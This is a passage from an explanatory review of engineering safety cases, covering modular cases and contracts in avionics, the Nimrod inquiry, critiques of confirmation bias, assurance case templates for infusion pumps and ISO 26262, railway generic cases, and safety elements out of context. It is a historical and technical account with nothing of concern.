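Kelly illustrates the second step with two modules, one whose argument holds at operating temperatures of 10 to 20°C and another whose argument holds at 20 to 30°C. Suppose the first is about a navigation program and the second is about the computer it runs on. The navigation module depends on the claim that no other program can overwrite the navigation program's memory. The computer module supports the claim that every program's memory is kept separate. These claims match, so the modules pass the first step.

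They fail the second. At 15°C the navigation argument holds, but nobody has shown that the computer keeps memory separate at that temperature. At 25°C the computer is within its range, but the navigation argument is outside its own. Both arguments hold only at exactly 20°C, and no aircraft can keep its electronics at a single temperature. If further testing allowed the supplier to extend the computer's range to 10–30°C, both arguments would hold from 10 to 20°C. The aircraft maker would then have to keep the equipment between those temperatures or extend the navigation argument too.

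Once the modules fit, the engineers record the result in a safety case contract. Kelly's contract is a table with four parts, which might look like this for the navigation program:

| Part of the contract | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Modules taking part | Navigation program; computer |
| Claims matched | "No other program can overwrite this program's memory" (needed by navigation); "Every program's memory is separate" (supported by computer) |
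| Context and evidence held to be consistent | Operating temperature of 10 to 20°C; test results from both modules |
| Cross-references resolved | The navigation module's reference to the computer module's description of its memory |

If the supplier later rewrites the computer module, engineers can check the new version against the contract. If it still complies, they can leave the navigation argument unchanged.

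### Conflicts that are harder to see

Kelly describes the consistency check as "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". The temperature conflict is unusually easy to find because both authors wrote down a range for the same quantity. Conflicts are often between two models that describe the system in different ways.

For example, one team may list the ways each component can fail and work out the effects, while another draws a fault tree. The same component failure can appear in both, and the teams may have made different assumptions about it. A calculation in one module may also treat two parts of the system as independent, although another module's system description shows that one depends on the other. If the engineer who did the calculation never wrote down the assumption of independence, comparing the two modules' declared context would not reveal the conflict.

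### Why interactions need their own argument

Even if every claim has support and all the context agrees, the modules may not form a complete safety case. A generic avionics argument by C. H. Pygott, included in Kelly's report, gives examples of what could be missing. A program that starts quickly might detect that a slower one is not yet communicating and report it as failed. The computer could use up much of its spare capacity this way before any real fault occurred. Or a program that supplies data to the engine manager might shut down too early and leave the engine manager running up uncontrollably. Someone arguing the safety of each program separately could easily miss both problems.

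Kelly therefore wants separate modules about interactions. Interactions can be intended, as when one program sends a value to another, or unintended, as when one program overwrites another's memory. A fault can also spread along an intended connection, for example when a broken processor floods a shared data line.

Engineers may be able to rule out many unintended interactions once for the whole computer, for example by showing that the memory hardware keeps programs apart. They cannot do the same for all failures of intended interactions, because whether one program sends another the wrong value depends on the arrangement of programs. But they can determine once whether the data line corrupts correct values, because that depends on the computer.

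Kelly reworked Pygott's argument into 14 modules, of which ten would ideally hold for any arrangement of programs. If engineers rewrote one program without affecting the declarations in its module, they would update only that module. If they added a third program, they would write a module for it and update only two of the existing 14. New hardware would affect more of the case. In a simpler example with four modules, a change to how the computer manages memory could affect all of them, because it could create new ways for programs to interfere with each other. These predictions are based on diagrams rather than measurements from a project.

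Modular safety cases also depend on the computer keeping its programs apart. In *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, Bate and Kelly (2003) say that designers have to establish this kind of separation before anyone can argue for the safety of each part separately, and that such properties are hard to add to a finished design. A modular safety case leaves open which programs will be present, but writing one requires knowing a good deal about the underlying platform.

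Kelly warns that when teams divide the work, two of them may each assume that the other is dealing with a safety objective, so that neither does. Every module could then look sound while the case as a whole was incomplete. He recommends planning the overall structure before the teams start on their own parts.

### Three rules for open claims

An author who leaves a claim open sets a requirement for someone else, often without knowing who. Kelly gives three rules for doing this.

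Kelly recommends keeping a module's context wide, because narrower conditions are more likely to conflict with those in another module. He compares this to a mains adaptor. One qualified for 110 to 250 volts will work in many more countries than one qualified for a narrower range. He accepts that some arguments hold only under narrow conditions, in which case the author has to say so. A wider context also requires more evidence, since the author needs to cover the whole range.

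An open claim should state the worst performance that is acceptable, rather than the performance the designers would prefer. Suppose a navigation program is safe if it loses no more than one sensor reading in a thousand, but its designers would prefer one in a million. Writing the preferred figure into the open claim would rule out a supplier who can promise one in ten thousand, which would be safe. Kelly suggests giving both figures where possible and labelling each.

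An open claim should specify the required result, such as the computer keeping programs' memory separate, and leave out the mechanism. A supplier with a different mechanism can then support the same claim, and the navigation team does not have to revise its argument when the mechanism changes.

An author can follow all three rules before anyone has chosen a supplier. But stating a limit requires some hazard analysis to determine how much error or interference the rest of the system can tolerate.

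### Trying the method on a mission computer

In 2006 the UK Ministry of Defence funded a trial by the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of five aerospace companies that included BAE Systems. The group wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft the ministry was buying from BAE. The project also had a conventional safety case, written in parallel, so the aircraft did not depend on the trial. The group planned to replace the conventional case with the modular one once the method was mature enough.

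Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, report that Kelly's contract tables did not work well. The engineers were unsure what the tables should cover and struggled to fit in all the information they needed. A table could record that one claim supported another, but it had no place for the reasoning, which could be complicated. The tables were also separate from the argument diagrams, so the diagrams did not show where the contracts were. Kelly co-authored the paper and helped develop the alternative.

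In the diagrams, authors marked an open claim with the same hollow diamond they used for parts they had not finished, so a reader could not tell whether the support should come from the same module or another one. Authors could instead name the module that would support the claim. This made the link visible, but they had to choose the module in advance and edit their own diagram if the choice changed.

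### A condition hidden below the claim

The group also found that engineers could misjudge how much a claim covered. In its simplified example, a module about application programs needs the claim that the computer's architecture prevents undesired communication between them. The architecture module contains a claim about partitioning (keeping programs in separate compartments) that appears to provide this support. But a context statement lower in that module limits part of the argument to two compartments, p and q. An engineer who read only the upper claim would think it covered every compartment.

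A claim also inherits the context attached to the claims above it, so an engineer has to look both above and below the partitioning claim to find out what it covers. Kelly required each module to declare all its context. That declaration includes the restriction to p and q, but the engineer still has to notice which claims the restriction affects.

Fenn and colleagues replaced the tables with contracts drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. Each contract is a small argument module, with the claim that needs support at the top and one or more supporting claims below. The engineers can set out their reasoning between them and explain why the support is good enough. They also attach the relevant context to each claim, including conditions from higher and lower in its original module. In the example, the restriction to p and q would appear next to the partitioning claim, where a reviewer could see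 it.

The applications module now refers only to the contract, and the contract refers to the architecture module. If engineers replace the architecture module, they rewrite the contract and leave the applications module unchanged. An author who does not yet know where the support for a claim will come from can mark the claim with a new symbol that means "a contract will support this claim", so readers do not mistake it for unfinished work.

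The group also gave up on matching context item by item, because teams that work independently describe different things. The team that writes the applications module may know nothing about the operating system modes that appear in the architecture module. Engineers instead have to show that the supporting claim is sufficient under all the conditions that apply to the claim above it, and make sure that both sets of conditions can be true at the same time.

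Checking that one context covers the other is a better test than looking for identical contexts. A computer argument valid from 0 to 40°C would be good enough for a navigation argument valid from 10 to 20°C. One valid from 20 to 30°C would not, even though the two ranges meet at 20°C. Fenn and colleagues still describe the compatibility of contexts as a complex problem that needs more work. Engineers can record their justification for a match in a contract module, but the module does not help them find assumptions that nobody wrote down.

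### The cost of changes

The companies had a strong financial reason to try modular safety cases. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a system depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. In many cases it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

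The engineers began by listing the changes they expected over the aircraft's life, such as new requirements from the air force or hardware becoming unavailable. They then chose module boundaries that would contain the most likely and most important changes. For each part of the software, they recorded what it guaranteed and what it depended on from other parts. After a change, they would check only the guarantees and dependencies it affected.

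The trial showed that engineers could write a modular safety case for this type of computer, but not that the case made changes cheaper. The process for certifying changes was still immature, and Fenn and colleagues expected savings but gave no measurements of them. They had worked from existing design documents, and thought the benefits would be greater if a project planned its modules from the start.

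Modular cases also cost more to set up, because engineers have to do more detailed analysis early on. The group therefore proposed five things to consider before adopting the method: the expected changes, the prospects for reuse, how modular the design is, how far suppliers will cooperate, and the size and complexity of the system. For a small system, even a complete reassessment might cost too little to justify the extra work of a modular case. With many modules, the diagrams became hard to follow, and the group had to limit which modules could refer to which.

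The group also saw an advantage for suppliers, who could describe a component's properties and dependencies in a module without knowing who would buy the component. They would no longer have to produce an artificial safety case for a product far from any actual hazard. In the trial, many modules described guaranteed properties and made no claim about safety. A safety argument appeared only when engineers put the modules together.

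Modular safety cases save money only if regulators give credit for work that a change has not affected. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, explain that under the aviation guidance DO-297, authorities certify only aircraft and engines but can approve data about a component, which makes the data easier to reuse. Conmy and Bate limit their own method for reusing component arguments to similar systems. They consider it potentially dangerous to compare the brakes on trains, aircraft and cars directly, because the hazards and tolerances differ so much.

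The working group refined its method in further large trials and published it as the Modular Software Safety Case process. In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat applied parts of the process to the fuel gauge in a Scania truck. They found that it gave no detailed guidance on tracing the effects of a change through the argument, although the savings depended on that step. The process also relied heavily on engineers predicting changes correctly.

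In the truck, one program estimated how much fuel was left and another turned on a warning light when the level fell below 7% of capacity. Each had its own safety case module. Jaradat and colleagues assumed that Scania would later add a display of the distance the truck could still travel. The engineers would merge the warning program into the fuel estimator to make room for the new program without recalculating the processor's time and memory budgets.

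This change affected three of the five modules in the example. The whole warning module had to merge with another, two claims about software requirements changed, and two sets of test and inspection results became out of date. The engineers had anticipated the change, but it removed one of the boundaries meant to contain such changes. Jaradat and colleagues propose labelling every item of evidence with its version and the versions of the documents and software it depends on. A program could then flag outdated evidence, but an engineer would still have to decide whether the claims it supports were true.

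## 2006 to 2017: the Nimrod inquiry, the critics, and templates fixed before development

In September 2006, the year the avionics trial began, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case was about eighteen months old, and BAE Systems, one of the companies in the trial, had carried out the first two of its three phases. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an inquiry into the wider causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

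### The Nimrod safety case

The aircraft had been refuelling in the air. Most likely, fuel overflowed through a valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. There it met a duct carrying air from the engines at about 400°C. The valve and the duct both worked as designed. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the Ministry of Defence's manual on air system safety cases, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. The danger came from the design, which engineers had made worse in stages between about 1969 and 1989.

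The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases, the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

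BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

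The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft, several of which concerned the place where the fire started:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
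| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

Air crews or mechanics could have corrected most of these, but the authors did not involve them. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed, and the full version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

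Haddon-Cave traces these failures to a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a record of something they already knew, so they had little reason to follow up an open hazard or check whether a fire extinguisher was really there. The ministry's manual adds that the false claim about fire suppression may itself have discouraged anyone from looking harder at the risk of fire. The Ariane 5 project had similarly relied on its navigation equipment's good record. But the Nimrod fleet's record was not clean, since a hot-air duct had ruptured on another aircraft in November 2004.

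The Review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, bringing the work back into the ministry, and giving crews and mechanics a major role in it. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) also warned nuclear engineers that a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it starts from the claim that the system is safe. Readers can also mistake the diagram's complexity for rigour. He endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, and show where they are not.

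Nimrod is an extreme example. The people who wrote its safety case were describing a design several decades old, during years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, and some of them hid unfinished work. A careful team writing early in development might not make the same mistakes. Still, Nimrod shows that three organisations can approve a safety case with a gap that any attentive reader would have found.

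### Fallacies in other safety cases

Safety cases written under better conditions also contained bad reasoning. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight found a significant number of logical fallacies in the three industrial safety cases they examined. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues classified such errors for engineers who develop or review safety arguments and may have no training in logic.

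One typical error is to treat the absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Thirty years without a fire is some evidence that fires are rare, but it is little help in judging the risk from a fault that needs an unusual combination of events, or the risk to an aircraft that crews have begun to use differently. Another error is to leave out contrary evidence, as the Nimrod safety case did with the record of fuel leaks.

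Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are across industries. A fallacious argument does not make a system dangerous, because its conclusion can still be true. But the survey matters to anyone who reuses arguments, because a fallacy in a pattern will reappear in every safety case based on it unless a reviewer catches it.

### Leveson's charge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to the purpose of safety cases as well as their execution. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence the same way. In her view, designers already try to convince themselves that their product is safe, so a second group doing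 the same adds little. She wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

Her objection extends to regulators. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion of the article *The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case leads the regulator to think like the people who present the evidence, when the regulator should be their adversary.

Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, replied by asking why the same bias did not plague civil aviation in the United States, where many of the engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf work for the manufacturer. A later post on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that its author saw no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. This is one expert's experience,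 and it suggests only that bias may be no worse under safety cases than under other systems.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the safety case regime that followed the Piper Alpha fire. Wilkinson argues that detailed rules could not have kept up with changes in offshore technology, and that the new regime made operators take much more responsibility for their own risks. These are good reasons to prefer safety cases to rules alone, but an operator who takes full responsibility for an argument can still be biased in writing it.

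People who work with safety cases have largely accepted the criticism about confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as that teams only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) describes a safety case free of it as extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the risk as greater when a team writes its safety case late.

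If so, an obvious precaution is to settle what would count as a good enough argument before anyone has a product to defend. Medical researchers do something similar when they publish a clinical trial's design before recruiting patients, so that they cannot choose the most flattering measure of success afterwards. In safety engineering, the idea developed largely around a hospital device.

### Safety cases for infusion pumps

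An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. By 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had concluded that many problems with these pumps came from their design, and that manufacturers could have corrected many of them while checking and testing the design. The agency published draft guidance that April and, after a trial with manufacturers, issued the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014.

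The guidance recommends that a manufacturer include an assurance case when it applies to sell a new or modified pump. The FDA already received design documents and test results, but it wanted the manufacturer to connect them. *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), an FDA document supporting the new paperwork requirement, describes the purpose as explaining how and why the pump meets the agency's safety requirements. The case should cover nine kinds of hazard where they apply: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological, chemical, and those from how people use the pump.

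The FDA therefore fixed a list of topics but left the argument to each manufacturer. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency wanted every newly developed device to have "its own unique safety case". A company that writes a new argument has to think about its own pump. It can also decide which claims to make, and how much evidence each one needs, after seeing the test results. The agency's reviewers must then judge each argument's structure from scratch.

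### One template for a class of products

Alan Wassyng, Mark Lawford and Tom Maibaum, at McMaster University in Canada, proposed with several colleagues to write the argument once for all infusion pumps. In *Can Product-Specific Assurance Case Templates Be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues (2015) begin by objecting that many existing standards describe how a company should develop a device instead of what the finished device must achieve, since a company can follow a good process and still make a dangerous pump.

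Their alternative is a template for the whole assurance case of every product in a class, which Kelly and McDermid had deliberately not attempted. The slides *A Template for an Assurance Case* (Wassyng, 2015) start from the cases for two products in the same class. The template can fix the claims where the arguments are the same, but it needs placeholders or alternative branches where the products differ.

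In a hazard called free flow, for example, gravity pulls the drug through the tube into the patient without the pump controlling it. One manufacturer may prevent this with a mechanical clamp and another with a software-controlled valve. A template could fix the claim that the patient receives no more than a stated volume if someone removes the tube from the pump. It would then have one branch for clamps and another for valves, each with the tests the manufacturer must run.

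Each placeholder also needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose the template allows at most 0.5 millilitres of uncontrolled flow in any of 100 trials. If a new pump lets through 0.6 millilitres in one trial, it fails. Without the template, the manufacturer might have argued that 0.6 millilitres is harmless for most drugs, or that the trial was unusual. That argument might be right, but the manufacturer would be choosing the limit after seeing the result.

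The template specifies the kind of evidence required and the standard it must meet before the evidence is produced. A design team can read it on the first day of the project and know what they will have to prove. Wassyng and colleagues propose that such templates could serve as standards. Regulators, manufacturers and outside experts could then debate the reasoning before it was applied to any particular pump.

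This requires experts to know the class of products well. For infusion pumps, they can draw on years of incident reports. They must also decide how broad to make the class. An insulin pump that a patient wears all day shares some hazards with a hospital pump that a nurse supervises, but a limit suitable for one could be dangerous for the other.

### A branch derived from ISO 26262

Committees would need a long time to write such templates from nothing, so it is quicker to start from a standard that an industry already uses. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, from McMaster and a Toyota research centre, took this approach in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* (2017). They wanted to encourage companies to assess safety before development, and to make up for the lack of any standard structure for assurance cases. They hoped that software might eventually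 do part of the work of turning the standard into a template. Chowdhury's doctoral thesis, *Assurance Case Templates* (2021), extended the work to a guide on vehicle cybersecurity.

ISO 26262 lends itself to this. Each clause sets requirements, which can become claims, and lists the documents the company must produce, which can become placeholders for evidence. The standard does not explain why the documents support the claims, so whoever writes the template has to supply that reasoning.

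The example below follows the standard's rules for hazard analysis, which produces the ASIL grades. The wording is illustrative. The top claim is that the safety goals for {the system} cover every hazardous event that needs one. A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement for the vehicle, such as "the system must not steer the car out of its lane". The context is a definition of {the system}, including its functions, its boundaries and the conditions in which it will operate. Five claims support the top claim:

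| Claim | Evidence to supply | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts have identified the hazardous events | {List of malfunctions and driving situations} | The analysts have considered every function, in every listed situation, for missing, excessive, insufficient and unintended output |
| The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability are justified | {Ratings, with reasons} | The ratings give no credit for the system's own safety mechanisms, and the analysts have chosen the higher rating wherever they were in doubt |
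| Each event has the correct ASIL | {Completed ASIL table} | Every grade matches the standard's table |
| Every event graded A to D has a safety goal | {List of safety goals} | Each goal has the highest ASIL of any event it covers |
| An independent reviewer has confirmed the analysis | {Review report} | The reviewer does not answer to the managers responsible for the system |

For the lane centering system that Becker and colleagues analysed, the first placeholder would include the event in which the system steers too little. The second would contain the ratings S3, E4 and C3, with reasons, and the third would contain ASIL D. The fourth would contain a goal such as "the system must steer enough to keep the car in its lane", also at ASIL D. The fifth would contain the reviewer's name and findings.

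The second criterion would have helped with an error like the Nimrod's, because it requires analysts to grade a hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms were missing. A fire extinguisher that is documented but was never installed then cannot lower the grade, although someone would still have to check later that a real extinguisher is there and works.

The branch also has two weaknesses that come from the standard. Several of its claims are about what analysts have done, which is the emphasis on process that Wassyng and colleagues wanted to avoid. A reviewer could accept all five claims and still not know whether the list of driving situations was complete. The second weakness is that ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. A template derived from it would have no branch for a system that is dangerous even when it works as specified, as the Nimrod's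 fuel valve and hot-air duct probably were.

Kelly had warned about this kind of safety case in a 2008 article that the MOD manual summarises. A team that works through a standard clause by clause can lose sight of whether its argument is convincing. Safety cases can also become routine through reuse. Kelly suggests that if every case in an industry starts to look the same, engineers may be forcing the issues into a structure that a regulator accepted before.

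### Generic safety cases on the railways

Railways also settle part of the argument in advance, but in a different way. The European standard for signalling electronics, CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2018), keeps the three levels of safety case that Kelly noted in 2001 (generic product, generic application and specific application) and sets rules for what passes between them.

Unlike a template, which contains no evidence until somebody fills it in, a generic product case is a finished argument about real equipment, with test results. It holds only under certain conditions, which the standard calls safety-related application conditions. For each condition, anyone who relies on the case must either show that the new safety case meets it or add it to the new case's own list.

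Suppose a supplier sells a points machine, the motor that moves the rails at a junction, and its safety case has three conditions:

| Condition in the product's safety case | Safety case for a type of junction | Safety case for one junction |
|---|---|---|
| The controller must cut the power if the rails have not moved within eight seconds | Meets the condition by including a timer in the design | Shows that the installers fitted and tested the timer |
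| The air temperature must stay between −25 and 50°C | Passes the condition on, because the location is unknown | Meets the condition by citing local weather records |
| Staff must inspect the lock every three months | Passes the condition on | Passes the condition to the railway, which adds the inspection to its maintenance plan |

The supplier does not need to know where the machine will be used, and the engineers at the junction do not need to repeat the supplier's tests. If the Ariane 4 navigation software had come with such a list, one entry could have given the highest horizontal velocity the software could handle, and the Ariane 5 team would have had to respond to it. But a list, like a pattern, contains only the conditions its author recognised.

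Guidance from the CRR, Ireland's railway regulator, allows an applicant to cite generic product and application cases in support, but only the safety case for the specific project can lead to acceptance. The final decision therefore rests with people who can inspect the actual site. The Nimrod safety case had no such check, since its authors described an aircraft that differed from the one the crews were flying.

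The May 2026 edition of EN 50129 still covers both generic systems and specific applications. Medical device makers now have guidance with a related aim. The ISO (2025) specification on assurance cases for health software describes such cases as a way for manufacturers to give hospitals the information they need to manage risks in their own networks.

### Whose bias remains

Fixing a template before development removes one opportunity for bias. The manufacturer can no longer set the standard of proof after seeing the results, or drop a claim because the evidence for it turned out badly. A template that required every hazard to be classified and closed would have stopped the handover of the Nimrod safety case in 2004 if it had been applied.

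The other opportunities remain. A template cannot make reviewers read what they sign, and somebody still has to fill in the placeholders, many of which call for judgement. ISO 26262 tells analysts to choose the higher rating if they are in doubt, which helps only those who feel doubt. A team convinced that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have rated its fire hazard as tolerable in any template, as the ministry's project team did on its own form.

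The largest remaining choice, which hazards the template covers, passes from the manufacturer to the template's author. The author is in some ways better placed to make it, because a committee writing for a whole class of products has no product of its own to launch and can invite critics who would never see one company's confidential safety case. But its members may have their own interests, especially if they come from the manufacturers, who will want criteria that their existing products can meet. And if the author misses a hazard, every product in the class may have the same gap, even though the paperwork looks complete.

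Britain's military aviation regulator considered this risk serious enough to refuse to publish a template. Its manual gives an example of a structured argument but warns readers not to use it as a template, because the regulator does not want people to fill in blanks "with minimal critical analysis". The manual does tell teams to settle the structure of their argument before they collect evidence. Otherwise they tend to build the best case they can from whatever documents they already have.

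A template can leave room for that work. Along with the fixed claims, it could require each team to search for hazards that the template does not mention and, as Leveson recommends, to assign the search to people whose task is to show that the product is unsafe. The acceptance criterion would have to be the quality of the search, since nobody can state in advance what it should find. The template would also need a rule about changes, because a limit is not really fixed if a manufacturer whose pump fails the free-flow test can persuade the committee to raise it before the next review. A regulator could let the committee revise the limit for future pumps but require the manufacturer of the failed pump to meet the original limit or justify the exception openly.

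How much this protects anyone depends on what the template's author knows about the class of products. An author who knows how earlier pumps harmed patients can set a meaningful limit on free flow before seeing the next design. For a new kind of product with no such history, much of the hazard list would be guesswork, and the open-ended search would have to find most of the real hazards.

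## From 2011: the safety element out of context in ISO 26262

Unlike someone writing a template for infusion pumps, a company that makes car parts may not know what its product will be used for. The same microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, might control the brakes in one car and a window motor in another. Under ISO 26262, the supplier can develop such a part as a safety element out of context (SEooC), working from assumed requirements.

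### Items and elements

In ISO 26262, an item is a system or combination of systems that performs a function, or part of one, for the vehicle as a whole, such as inflating the airbags in a crash. An element is any building block of an item. According to Part 10 of the standard (ISO, 2018), an element can be a system, a component, a hardware part or a software unit. A system links at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator (a device, such as a motor, that carries out the controller's commands). A microcontroller on its own is a component.

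Engineers start safety work under the standard by describing the item's functions, boundary, operating conditions and known hazards (ISO, 2018, Part 2). They then grade the hazardous events, set safety goals, and derive detailed requirements for hardware and software. These requirements normally keep the ASIL of the goal they came from.

A supplier without a vehicle cannot follow this sequence, so an out-of-context element can never be an item, however large it is. In Part 10's airbag example, one hazard is that the airbag inflates when there has been no crash. The carmaker can fit two accelerometers, which detect sudden deceleration, and two independent firing circuits that must both close to inflate the airbag, so a false reading from one accelerometer is not enough. In a car with a single accelerometer, the same fault could inflate the airbag while someone is driving. The accelerometer's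 manufacturer cannot tell from its own product which kind of car it will be used in.

For this reason, the first edition of Part 10 (ISO, 2012) says an assessor can judge functional safety, meaning freedom from unreasonable risk due to malfunctioning electronics, only for the whole item. An assessment at the supplier's site feeds into the carmaker's later one. The standard's vocabulary (ISO, 2018) similarly defines "ASIL capability" as the ability of an item or element to meet assumed safety requirements with a given ASIL, so a chip with ASIL D capability can still end up in an unsafe braking system.

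### What the supplier does

The supplier's work has six steps:

1. Assume a scope: what the element does, where its boundaries are and what kind of vehicle it is for.
2. Assume the surrounding design: what the element will connect to, and which faults other parts of the car will detect.
3. Assume safety requirements for the element and give each one an ASIL.
4. Develop the element and verify it against those requirements, as rigorously as the ASIL demands.
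5. Write a safety manual, which contains the assumed requirements, the assumptions of use and the instructions for installing the element safely.
6. Hand over the element and the manual, with a safety case arguing that the element meets its assumed requirements.

Suppliers can get help with these assumptions. For *Components taken out of context*, Rogerson interviewed engineers at four companies that make or design chips, shortly before the standard's second edition came out in 2018. They said they talked to carmakers, and to the companies that sell complete units to carmakers, before settling on their assumptions. Linear Technology, which made battery management chips, asked carmakers about their plans, made assumptions about cell voltages and considered dangers such as overcharging. An engineer at Renesas wanted requirements generic enough to serve more than one safety goal. Kelly's advice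 to keep a module's context wide has the same purpose.

*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), published by ZVEI, the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, has an example that shows where assumptions of use come from. Engineers analyse software for a steering column lock in a known design, but a supplier could sell similar software separately. The software receives the car's speed over the vehicle's internal network and engages the lock only if the car is stationary. If it wrongly took the speed to be zero, the lock could engage while the car was moving and the driver would be unable to steer.

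The engineers guard against this by accepting a reading of zero only if the message has the right sequence number and a correct checksum, a number calculated from the message to reveal corruption. This check shows that the message arrived intact, but not that the sender measured the speed correctly. The rest of the car must therefore supply a speed signal that meets ASIL D. ZVEI also simplifies its example by assuming that the hardware handles its own random faults and that the software runs as a single repeating task without interrupts.

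If a supplier sold this software out of context, its safety manual would need entries like these:

| Entry in the safety manual | Kind of entry | What the buyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The software never commands the lock to engage while the car is moving (ASIL D) | Assumed safety requirement | Compare it with the requirement from the car's own hazard analysis |
| The speed signal shall meet ASIL D and carry a sequence number and checksum | Assumption of use | Obtain evidence from whoever supplies the signal |
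| The microcontroller shall detect random faults in its processor and memory | Assumption of use | Choose a suitable chip and switch on its checks |
| The software shall run as a single repeating task without interrupts | Assumption of use | Plan the other software on the same chip accordingly |

In the safety documentation for its microcontrollers, Microchip uses "shall" for binding instructions and "should" for recommendations. In its entry on assumptions of use, Microchip defines them as assumptions about the conditions in which the customer uses the chip, and adds that the system integrator, who builds the chip into a system, "shall" verify and fulfil all of them. Researchers later wrote similar entries as formal contracts and tried them on a wheel loader.

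### Systems, hardware and software

Part 10 has separate examples for a system, a hardware component and a software component (ISO, 2018, contents list). These elements need different assumptions, partly because they are integrated into the vehicle at different levels and partly because they fail in different ways.

The supplier of a complete system has to assume the most about the vehicle. Someone selling a whole steering lock, with its sensor, controller and motor, must decide what the lock does for the car, which hazards it could cause and how serious those are. But the supplier controls most of the design, so it needs fewer assumptions about the components inside.

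A chip supplier is further from the vehicle, so it has to translate hypothetical safety goals for a car into technical requirements for a chip. It also has to estimate how often the chip will fail, because hardware wears out and suffers random faults. Microchip expresses this rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. It also defines a residual rate, adjusted for the circuits the customer uses and the proportion of failures that the safety checks cover.

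Suppose a chip has a failure rate of 100 FIT, every failure is potentially dangerous, and the checks detect 99% of them. The residual rate of undetected failures is 100 × (1 − 0.99) = 1 FIT. If the buyer leaves out one of the recommended self-tests and detection falls to 90%, the residual rate rises to 10 FIT. The supplier can measure or estimate the chip's failure rate in advance, but the residual rate depends on what the buyer does.

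Software does not wear out, so ZVEI does not apply a failure rate to it. A fault in a program either leads to a breach of a safety requirement or it does not. The supplier's assumptions mostly concern the program's inputs and whether other programs could overwrite its memory, delay it or corrupt its messages. Even software with no safety function needs such assumptions. ZVEI calls software "silent" if it does not interfere with other programs' memory, but this holds only under the conditions in the software's safety manual.

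### What the buyer has to check

The buyer derives requirements from the car's own safety goals in the usual way, then compares them with the assumed requirements in the manual. An element developed for a higher ASIL than the car needs is acceptable, but one developed for a lower ASIL is a mismatch. If the car needs something the element does not provide, such as a warning to the driver that the lock is stuck, the buyer must supply it elsewhere.

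Next the buyer checks every assumption of use that applies and follows the manual's instructions during installation. ZVEI makes the buyer responsible for showing that the element and the rest of the software together meet the car's safety goals. This work may include tests specified in the manual, and ZVEI warns that companies can easily overlook it when they decide to buy an SEooC.

Checking the wording of each entry in the table above may not be enough. Suppose the car's speed sensors cannot detect movement below 3 km/h and report zero instead. The signal could meet its ASIL D requirement as written and arrive with a valid checksum, and the software could still lock the steering while the car rolls slowly down a drive. The supplier assumed that zero meant stationary, while the carmaker's engineers knew that it could also mean slow movement, and checking the table would not reveal this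 difference to either of them.
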